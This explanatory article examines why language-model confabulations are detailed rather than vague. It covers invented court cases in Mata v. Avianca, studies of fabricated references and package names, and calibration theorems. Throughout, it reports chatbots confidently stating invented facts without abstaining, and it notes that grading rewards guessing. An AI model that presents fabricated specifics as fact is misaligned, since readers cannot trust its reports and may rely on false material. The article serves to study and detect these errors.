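# Why language model confabulations are detailed and coherent rather than vague

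## What a confabulation is and what needs explaining

In artificial intelligence research, a confabulation is a false detail that a language model produces to fill a gap in its knowledge. The detail is specific and looks like a fact, such as a name, a date, a number, a citation or a court case. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. "Hallucination" is the broader and more familiar term for false or unsupported output.

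In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and described it as a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and none of the chatbots declined to answer or asked for more context. In genomics, PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) presented in *Building pangenome graphs* to represent the variation among many genomes in a single graph.

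### Four properties of a convincing answer

Answers like these convince through a mixture of four properties that are easy to confuse. Fluency is grammatical, natural wording. Coherence is how well the parts of an answer fit together, whether or not they are true. Specificity is how precisely an answer identifies a fact. For example, "10 March 1879" is more specific than "1879", which is more specific than "the 1870s". Expressed confidence is how certain the wording sounds. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty.

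Claude's reply about PGGB reads well, is specific enough to name a stock exchange, and expresses no doubt about the expansion, but it is not coherent. The initials of the fund's name do not spell PGGB, and "privately held" is an odd description of a fund that anyone can buy on a public exchange. The other two expansions do fit the letters. ChatGPT first acknowledges that the abbreviation can mean different things, which lowers the expressed confidence a little, but its expansion is as exact as the others.

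The distinction matters because each property may have its own cause, and fixing one can leave the others as they were. Putting "probably" in front of an invented date lowers the expressed confidence but doesn't change the date. Replacing the date with a decade lowers the specificity and may make a false statement true. Fluency is the least informative of the four because current models are fluent by default, as Kim and colleagues point out, so it doesn't usefully distinguish errors from correct answers.

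People can also produce the usual form of an answer without knowing the answer. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset in which people answered questions whose answers they did not know. One question was about the contribution rules for a Roth IRA, an American retirement account. The respondent made up a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory distributions at 65, but used only terms from financial regulation. Another question was about GROUP BY, a clause in the database language SQL that groups rows together. The respondent wrongly described it as splitting a query into parallel parts, but still introduced the clause, then explained its mechanism, then its use, as a technical explanation usually does.

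### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To write, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again. Sampling means picking each token at random in proportion to its probability, which is why the same question can get different answers on different runs.

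A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, human preferences or rewards. The three chatbots that failed on PGGB had all gone through both stages.

A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues make the common comparison with a weather forecaster. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, and it rains on about thirty of them, the forecasts are well calibrated.

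A well-calibrated model can still give false answers. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because a day sampled from them will be right about once in 365 tries. But if the system prints the sampled day, the answer will almost always be false, and the printed sentence won't show how low its probability was. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model that is always wrong and assigns 0% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero.

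A model that is uncertain can abstain or hedge. Abstaining means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Hedging means marking doubt with wording such as "probably" or "I believe" without changing the claim itself. Models differ widely in how often they abstain. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of them and a wrong answer to 20.8%, while o4-mini gave no answer to 2.6% and a wrong answer to 76.8%. So a language model that lacks a fact does not always produce a specific wrong answer.

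### A word from neurology

Doctors described confabulation in patients long before anyone applied the word to software. Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues (2011), in *Confabulations (I)*, trace the idea to the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff, who wrote of "pseudo-reminiscences" in patients who believed their own false statements. Bonhoeffer, Wernicke, Pick and Kraepelin later called the phenomenon confabulation. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous, dream-like inventions from "confabulation of embarrassment", in which a patient seems to cover a gap in memory. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, the second type is now called provoked confabulation because questioning brings it out.

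Chatbot errors resemble the type known as provoked confabulation. The medical reference work StatPearls gives the example of a patient who is asked to name the forty-fourth president of the United States and names the wrong person instead of admitting ignorance. It also records the phrase "honest lying", since the patient does not intend to deceive.

Confabulated answers can be quite exact. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with damage to the frontal part of the brain, who correctly reports that he is married with four children. Asked how long he has been married, he answers "4 months", when the truth is 30 years. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he replies that they are adopted, which is also false but makes his first answer consistent with having four children. Some patients instead produce bizarre stories that contradict themselves. But the everyday type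 of confabulation may be "coherent, internally consistent, and relatively commonplace", as *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* notes, quoting the neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch.

By early 2023 "hallucination" was the common word for chatbots' falsehoods, and several writers wanted to replace it. *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate*, a blog post from March 2023, compared language models with split-brain patients, who invent elaborate reasons for movements that the other half of the brain has started. It also proposed that because the correct answer normally follows a factual question in the training text, the model puts something plausible in the same place.

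Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued on medical grounds for "confabulation" over "hallucination", because a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus and a language model has no sensory experience. They admitted that "confabulation" is less widely understood and less evocative. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, also preferred the word because it is more considerate towards people with mental illness and because it also covers something healthy people do when they reconstruct a memory or retell a story. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, proposed keeping both words, with "hallucination" for speech-recognition systems, which sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke, and "confabulation" for the invented facts of language models.

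Both "hallucination" and "confabulation" compare language models to the human mind, and the comparison has limits. Patients who confabulate believe what they tell the doctor. De Boer and colleagues find the likeness in observable behaviour, since both patients and models fill gaps with coherent material, but call the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* rejects the hallucination metaphor, arguing that perception normally tracks the world and occasionally fails, whereas nothing in a chatbot's process checks whether the text is true. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, takes nearly the opposite view. He said of confabulations that "they are exactly what people do", in a talk that Marcus transcribes and disputes in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*.

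### Two technical definitions that conflict

Researchers who use "confabulation" have not settled on its meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. In its example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, given identical instructions. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also associates the word with answers that are inconsistent across repeated samples.

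Kim and colleagues define confabulation in almost the opposite way. They rephrase the question, vary the instructions and change the sampling settings. If any of these changes produces the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", because the model had the knowledge. They call an error a confabulation only if every version of the question gets a wrong answer and none gets an expression of doubt. The sotorasib error would therefore be a confabulation under the first definition and a semantic illusion under the second. A common misconception that a model learned from its training data and repeats every time would be a confabulation only under the second. The result of the test also depends on how many versions they try, because further rephrasings can move an error out of the confabulation class but never into it.

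The older word, "hallucination", is no better defined. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. This makes error rates hard to compare between papers, since one may count "I'm not sure, but maybe 1879" as a hallucination and another may not.

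In the plain sense, a confabulation is a false but specific detail that fills a gap, and it doesn't have to meet either test. An invented citation is a confabulation whether it changes from run to run or stays the same. The choice of definition does matter for detection, because a method that looks for disagreement among samples cannot detect an invention that the model repeats every time.

### What partial knowledge allows

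Someone who doesn't know a fact usually knows something about it, and this partial knowledge makes the behaviour of models puzzling. Suppose a speaker asked for an engineer's date of birth is 90% sure that it fell in the 1870s but has no idea where in the decade. Any particular year then has a 9% chance of being right, and any particular day has a chance of about one in four thousand. The answer "10 March 1879" sounds better informed than "in the 1870s", but it is almost certainly false, while the vaguer answer is very probably true.

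A careful speaker who knows the decade of an event but not the day can name the decade, hedge, or decline to answer. Naming the decade is often the most useful option, because it passes on what the speaker knows. A language model often does none of these and gives a specific day. Yet if the probabilities it assigns to single days in the 1870s add up to 90%, it seems to have, in some form, the information needed to name the decade.

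A gap in knowledge cannot fully explain confabulation, and medical evidence supports this. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues report that patients with Korsakoff syndrome tend to stop confabulating even while their severe amnesia persists, and healthy people do not usually confabulate when their memory lapses. Neurologists disagree about what else causes it. For language models, the other possible causes include the training text and the grading of answers, which Kalai and colleagues say rewards guessing over abstaining.

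A confident wrong answer gives the reader no cue to check it. An exact date or a complete citation may even discourage checking, because people who give such details have usually looked them up. This raises the questions of why models give specifics when a vaguer answer is available and more likely to be true, and whether anything in a model's output or internal computations can be used to detect an invented detail before someone relies on it.

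## What invented references, court cases and biographies look like

Invented references and court cases are the best-documented confabulations because each includes a specific location, such as a journal page or a volume of law reports, where anyone can look for it. Each also has many separate fields, so readers can see which parts are real and which are made up.

### A case and a citation from *Mata v. Avianca*

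Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers answered with a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and when the court demanded copies, they filed excerpts that also came from ChatGPT. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel examined three of the invented decisions in detail and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

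One invented case was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation gives the parties, the volume and first page of the law report, the court and the year. "F.3d" is the third series of the Federal Reporter, and "11th Cir." is the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

| Part of the decision | What ChatGPT wrote | What exists |
|---|---|---|
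| Parties | Varghese against China Southern Airlines | The court has had no party named Varghese since its electronic filing began in 2010 |
| Volume and page | 925 F.3d 1339 | A real volume; the page belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, which another court decided in 2019 |
| Docket number | 18-13694 | A real number, which belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Judges | Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | Three real judges, but Higginbotham sits on a different appeals court |
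| Law | The Montreal Convention and section 362(a) of the Bankruptcy Code | Both are real and relevant to the lawyers' question |
| Facts | An overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York with a layover in Guangzhou | No such case |
| Precedents | Castel lists twelve | Six do not exist as cited; six exist but do not support the point |

The plaintiff and the story are invented. Most of the rest is real material in the wrong place, and the decision follows the conventions of American case law. Even the docket number fits the 2019 date, since federal docket numbers begin with the year of filing and an appeal filed in 2018 could well be decided the next year.

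One of the nonexistent precedents is *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.*, 516 F.3d 1237, 1254 (11th Cir. 2008). The Supreme Court did decide a case with that name in 1996, but its citation is 516 U.S. 217, and it concerns damages for a relative's death, not bankruptcy. The invented citation keeps the name and volume number but replaces the Supreme Court's reports with the Federal Reporter. The court, year and page fit the new series, since volume 516 of F.3d contains Eleventh Circuit decisions from 2008, and page 1237 falls inside one of them, *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*. The citation for a second precedent, *In re BDC 56 LLC*, also has the right name and volume number but the wrong series.

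Castel gives the date of the real decision found at the volume and page of eight of the invented citations. The invented year is right for the volume in all eight, which is unlikely to be luck. The court is right in four. A model could learn which years go with which volumes from the many real citations in its training text, without knowing any of the cases.

The paragraphs of an invented court opinion were much less consistent with one another than the fields of a citation, at least in ChatGPT as it stood in early 2023. *Varghese* begins as a claim by Susan Varghese for the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, whom the airline would not let board. Anish files for one type of bankruptcy and later, without explanation, is in a different type. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

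Invented details about people and companies follow the same pattern. Another of the fake decisions, *Miller v. United Airlines*, starts from the real crash of United Airlines Flight 585 in 1991. In the decision, the airline then files for bankruptcy on 4 December 1992. Castel found no public record of a United bankruptcy around that time, and the company appears to have filed in 2002. The decision also lists Alberto R. Gonzales, the name of a former United States Attorney General, as one of the airline's lawyers, supposedly from the firm Curtis, Mallet-Prevost, Colt & Mosle. A reader who recognises the crash or the name has some reason to trust the bankruptcy date too.

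### References that models write on request

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short literature reviews in April 2023. They found that 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited and 18% of those GPT-4 cited did not exist.

Those models are now old, but it is still useful to see which parts of their references were real. About 98% of the nonexistent articles named a real journal. All 636 references followed American Psychological Association (APA) style, and real and invented ones had the same kinds of formatting errors, mostly in the capitalization of titles. Of the book chapters that each model cited, 70% did not exist. In contrast to the articles, more than half of GPT-3.5's invented chapters were attributed to books that did not exist either.

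Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o in June 2025, using three mental disorders as topics. GPT-4o invented 35 of its 176 references (19.9%). It gave 33 of these a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication online. Twelve of the codes did not work, and 21 led to real papers on unrelated subjects, much as the page number of *Varghese* leads to *J.D. v. Azar*. GPT-4o invented 6% of the references for major depression, which has a large literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which have smaller ones.

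Even the references to real works had errors, most often in details that nobody could guess from the topic. About 38% of the DOIs and 30% of the volume and page numbers were wrong, compared with roughly 15% of the titles, journals and author lists. The error rates for titles and authors are somewhat understated, because Linardon and colleagues counted a work as real only if its title and authors were close to those of an actual publication.

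*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) is a larger and more recent comparison, covering ten models and 69,557 references. Naser looked for each reference in three bibliographic databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100 on title, authors and year. The share of references that scored below 80, the pass mark, ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These figures overstate how often the models invented references. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. With a pass mark of 65, the range narrows to 9.3% to 23.8%, and the failure rate over all ten models drops from about 42% to about 17%.

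Of the references that failed the stricter test, only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. Another 31% were near misses, which Naser describes as corrupted versions of real titles. This suggests that models more often distort a real reference than make one up from nothing. But a generic academic title will resemble some real title by chance, so a near miss does not prove that the model started from the paper it resembles.

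Invented references are hard to spot by eye. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that in neurocritical care, a small medical specialty, 27% of the references from GPT and 50% of those from xAI's Grok did not exist. Many of the invented ones had plausible authors, a recognisable journal, and consistent volume and page numbers.

### Invented references in published papers

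In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to see what authors publish, since experiments show only what models write. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host research before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

In the audit, Zhao and colleagues checked whether each reference existed by searching for its title. They first searched an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of the titles. They then used a language model to remove entries that were probably not academic works, extracted the remaining titles more carefully and searched again, which left 1.54% without a match. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear record of it or consistent signs that several papers had cited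 the same title.

Formatting errors and gaps in the catalogues cause some real titles to fail every matching step, so Zhao and colleagues do not label any single reference as invented. The share of references with no match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and they treat the excess over the earlier rate as invented references. By August 2025 this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

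Extending the trend through the last four months of 2025 gives an estimate of 146,932 invented references for the year. Zhao and colleagues call this estimate conservative because it counts only nonexistent titles and excludes misspelled ones. The excess could have causes other than language models, but it was larger in arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44).

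The authors' names suggest where the details come from. On arXiv, names in invented references were 22.2% less likely than names in real ones to match any researcher's profile, so some of these people probably don't exist. The names that did match belonged to unusually prominent researchers, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. The invented references credit these real researchers with papers that don't exist. Male names were 6.4 percentage points more common, which Zhao and colleagues call suggestive.

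One would expect this skew towards prominent people if a model fills the author field with names that appear often near the topic in its training text, rather than with random names, and then adds a title that fits. Models also favour prominent work when they cite real papers. In Naser's study, the median citation count of the real papers each model cited ranged from about 360 to 1,130, compared with a typical median of 50 to 100 in those fields. Zhao and colleagues also found that the valid references in affected papers favour prominent authors, although that could partly reflect the habits of the people who wrote the papers.

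Models follow the less visible conventions of authorship less closely. In many fields the most senior author is listed last, but invented references follow this order less often than real ones. Invented references also list fewer authors. Naser found "et al." in 22% of the verified references but only 5% of the rest.

Such lapses seldom lead anyone to notice that a reference is invented. Zhao and colleagues compared bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

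### Court filings and software packages

No comparable audit exists for court filings, but Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a running list of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The legal technology company Vaquill puts the total on 10 October 2026 at 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States.

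Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these cases involve people representing themselves. The total depends on how many people use AI for legal work and how often courts notice and write about the results, so it is not an error rate.

Language models also invent names of software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from public registries. Unlike a reference, a package name has no date, author or page number that must fit together. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five recent models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the package names in their answers against the Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the names did not exist at the time.

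Small models can do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for eight models, and 63.1% for one small model writing Rust code.

The five models Churilov tested all invented the same 104 package names. These make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages. Churilov asked each model each question only once, so the names recurred across questions and models, not across reruns of one question.

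Invented references seem to vary more between runs than real ones. Naser ran each request three times and found that 28.6% of the references a model gave in only one run were real, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in two or three runs. Some detection methods use this difference.

Recurring package names often have a recognisable origin. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one character away from a real package name. Churilov suggests that others come from tutorials that call a package by an informal name. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that 38.9% of the most frequent inventions in Rust reuse names from other programming languages or platforms, such as "winuser" from Microsoft Windows. These package names resemble the *Zicherman* citation, in which a real name appears in the wrong series of law reports.

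### Whether false text reads more like a story

Sui and colleagues, who argued for the word "confabulation", also tested whether false text is more story-like and more coherent than true text. They used three existing dialogue datasets with replies labelled as hallucinated or truthful. FaithDial supplied 21,445 replies written by people. BEGIN mixes human replies with the output of older models such as GPT-2. HaluEval contains 10,000 plausible but false replies from ChatGPT and 10,000 correct counterparts. To score how story-like each reply was, which they call narrativity, they trained a classifier on Reddit texts that experts had marked as stories or not. The score was the probability the classifier assigned to the reply being a story.

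Hallucinated replies had higher average scores than truthful ones in all three collections: 0.62 against 0.52 in FaithDial, 0.66 against 0.56 in BEGIN, and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval. The gap is smallest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation, in HaluEval, the only collection in which all the false replies come from a chatbot. The labels may widen the gap in FaithDial, because "generic" and "uncooperative" replies count as truthful there and are unlikely to tell a story.

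Sui and colleagues offer modest evidence that false replies are more story-like, but very little that they are more coherent or more exact. They used a second classifier to score the coherence of each dialogue and found that coherence rises with narrativity across 65,287 observations. But narrativity explains almost none of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.004), and this analysis does not directly compare hallucinated replies with truthful ones. Narrativity is also different from specificity, since a reply can give an exact date without telling a story.

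### Whether the counts exaggerate specificity

Counts of invented references, cases and packages cover only falsehoods that someone can look up. A vague false statement, such as "several courts have accepted this argument", contains nothing specific to look up, so it is rarely counted. These counts may therefore make confabulations seem more specific than they usually are.

Some evidence supports this objection. Zhao and colleagues call invented titles the most detectable form of the problem, and they believe that real references attached to claims they do not support are more common. *Varghese* contains both kinds of error. Searching for the twelve precedents it cites would expose the six that do not exist as cited, but the other six would pass until somebody read them. Court records show a similar mixture. According to Social Science Space, invented citations were the most frequent type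 of incident up to mid-December 2025, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common.

Users also ask for specifics. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who used ChatGPT in the Mata case, first asked it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. ChatGPT replied in general terms and cited no cases. It said the answer depends on the law of the country where the suit is filed, but Castel notes that courts generally read the Convention as seeking a uniform time limit. This error was vague, and a list of fake cases would not include it. The invented cases appeared only after Schwartz typed requests such as "show me more cases".

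Naser found the same thing on a larger scale. None of the 3,030 replies to questions that did not ask for references contained one. However, the software that searched these replies used a stricter definition of a reference and may have missed informal mentions. Walters and Wilder asked for at least five references per review, and Linardon and colleagues for at least twenty. Their results show how often exact details are false when a user requests them, but not how often a model gives exact details unprompted when a vaguer answer would do.

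However, selection cannot explain all of this detail. Walters and Wilder examined every reference, real or invented, and found that hardly any were incomplete. At most 2% of the articles and chapters lacked page numbers, though a model with no information about the pages could have left them out. GPT-4o could likewise have omitted the DOI, but it supplied one for nearly all of the references it invented.

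Models can also return fewer items than the user asks for. GPT-3.5 cited fewer than the five requested works in 12 of its 42 reviews. In Naser's study, the two GPT-5 models gave about half as many references as the other eight and had the lowest failure rates under the stricter test. When a model does write a reference, though, it usually fills in every field, including those it has no information about.

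It is less clear whether the same holds for ordinary questions whose answers do not need a standard form. To find out, researchers would need to take a random sample of a model's answers and grade how specific every error is, including the vague ones, but none of these studies did that.

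## How next-word training teaches the form of a fact without the fact

Language models usually fill in every field of a reference, even those they have no information about, and they can answer questions about people in the same way. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", at Harvard in 2005. Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", at MIT in 2007. ChatGPT gave a third title and the year 2002. All three titles and years are wrong, but every answer has the parts a description of a dissertation should have, and the titles suit the field. This pattern begins in the first stage of training, when a base model learns to predict text.

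### What the training objective rewards

Developers train a base model by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the training text as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the loss, which is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that it gave 1/365 has a loss of 5.90. The objective has no separate term for truth. Giving probability to a false statement raises the loss only because it leaves less probability for what the sources wrote.

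Learning a regular pattern lowers the loss on many sentences at once. Every sentence about someone's birth helps to teach the model that a date often follows "born on", and every journal reference helps to teach it that the volume number comes before the pages. Learning one person's birthday lowers the loss only on sentences about that person, and no other sentences help to predict it. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary, as opposed to systematic facts such as 572 < 120523. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to numbers it has never seen, but it has to memorise each birthday.

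Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed the two kinds of learning at different times. They trained small language models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of residence. Very early in training, the models learned how often each value occurs across the population. The loss then plateaued at the best level achievable from these frequencies alone, without information about any individual. The models began to connect names with their details only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the biographies.

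A model on the plateau can complete "James Frida Zhu's life began on" with a well-formed date that is almost certainly wrong. In the earliest phase, the models attended relatively little to the person's name when they predicted a detail, and more to the words that indicated the kind of detail to predict, such as "life began on" for a birthday.

As soon as the models began to learn details about the people in the training data, they also became overconfident about people who were not in it, and favoured particular wrong values for them. They were still less confident about these people than about the ones they had learned about. An invented detail is therefore not always a random draw from the general pattern, although a random draw is enough to explain why the detail is specific.

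### A birthday worked through

Suppose that 90% of the sentences about someone's birth in a training corpus name a day of the year, and the other 10% say something vaguer, such as "in the spring". The model knows nothing about one particular person, so it can do no better than spread its probability for a named day evenly over 365 days. If all the vague wordings count as one, the only thing left to set is q, the probability of naming a day at all. The average loss on sentences about this person's birth is then:

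L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q) + 0.9 ln 365

The first two terms measure how well the model predicts whether the sentence will be exact or vague. The last term is the loss from not knowing the day, which is 5.31 nats for any value of q.

| Probability of naming a day | Average loss in nats | Names the right day | Names a wrong day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.63 | 0.25% | 89.75% |
| 50% | 6.00 | 0.14% | 49.86% |
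| 10% | 7.39 | 0.03% | 9.97% |
| 0% | infinite | 0% | 0% |

The loss is lowest when the model matches the corpus. A model that is vague 90% of the time makes far fewer false statements, but its loss is 1.76 nats higher, so further training makes it name days more often. The better-trained model names a day 90% of the time, as the corpus does, and is right about 0.25% of the time.

An exact date in human writing usually means the writer knew it, because people who don't know a date tend to write something vaguer or leave the subject out. The model reproduces how specific its sources were without having the facts their writers had.

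Learning the birthday would cut the loss to 0.33 nats, so training does reward it. But if the date was never in the data, or the model didn't retain it, the model gets the lowest loss still available by producing exact dates as often as the sources did.

The example includes no context that would predict vagueness. Historians often give approximate dates for medieval people, such as "c. 1340", and a model can learn to do the same. It will then be vague where its sources were vague, which may not be where the model lacks the fact.

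### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns how often a base model errs. It starts from the "missing mass", the probability that the next fact drawn from the source of the training data is one the data did not contain. Nobody can observe this directly, but the classical Good–Turing estimate approximates it by the share of facts in the training data that are "monofacts", Kalai and Vempala's term for facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the facts are monofacts, the next fact drawn has about a 20% chance of being new.

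A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for statements it has not seen. Calibration here applies to whole facts, so that the statements a model generates with a given probability turn up in the source text with that same probability on average. But the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets:

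hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × |facts| / |possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the last two terms are small when the corpus is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunch posts it writes. The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each document holds at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt.

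Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know". They compared writing a text with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given text is valid, and proved that:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- err is the probability that the model's output belongs to E.
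- err_iiv is the error rate when the model serves as a classifier for the question "Is it valid?" Half of the test texts are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total that those texts have in the training distribution.

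The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts a false text, the model generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice the text's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. When the classifier rejects true texts, a calibrated model gives all the rejected texts, true and false, the same total probability that the rejected true texts have in the training distribution. The model gives each rejected text at most 1/|E|, so the true ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest falls on false texts.

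Training tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up together would lower the loss, so training should correct the error if the model is flexible enough to make that change.

In the birthday example, there are 364 wrong days and two valid statements (the right day and the vague one). A model that matches the corpus gives each day a probability of 0.9/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects the true date and err_iiv is 0.45. With δ at zero, the inequality gives a lower bound of 89.5% on the error rate, and the actual rate is 89.75%. For the cautious model that names a day 10% of the time, δ rises to 0.8 and the lower bound drops to 9.5%, against an actual rate of 9.97%.

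For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derived a bound based on singletons, which also holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. With 100 million training examples, small corrections would lower that figure to about 18%. National capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

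The bound is close to the best possible. In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues construct a general form of the birthday model that is calibrated and has an error rate barely above the singleton rate. It memorises every answer in the training data. For any other question, it abstains as often as the source text does, and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random.

### What the theorems leave out

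These results explain why a base model makes errors, but they do little to explain why the errors are so exact. In the singleton theorem, every response is either an abstention or an item from a fixed list, such as the days of the year. A vague answer such as "in the spring" is not on the list, and the theorem takes as given how often the source text answers rather than abstains. A corpus that mostly gave dates by decade would produce a calibrated model that did the same and was often right. The specificity therefore comes from maximum-likelihood training and the habits of the people who wrote the corpus. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" in the 2025 version of their work, but they use it to illustrate how exam-style grading rewards guesses, which applies to later stages of development.

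Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid false statements by giving up calibration. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. If the training data is entirely true, every false statement a model makes is an innovation. They proved that, conversely, a model that innovates nearly always gives some probability to false statements. The chance that it does is at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of statements outside the training data.

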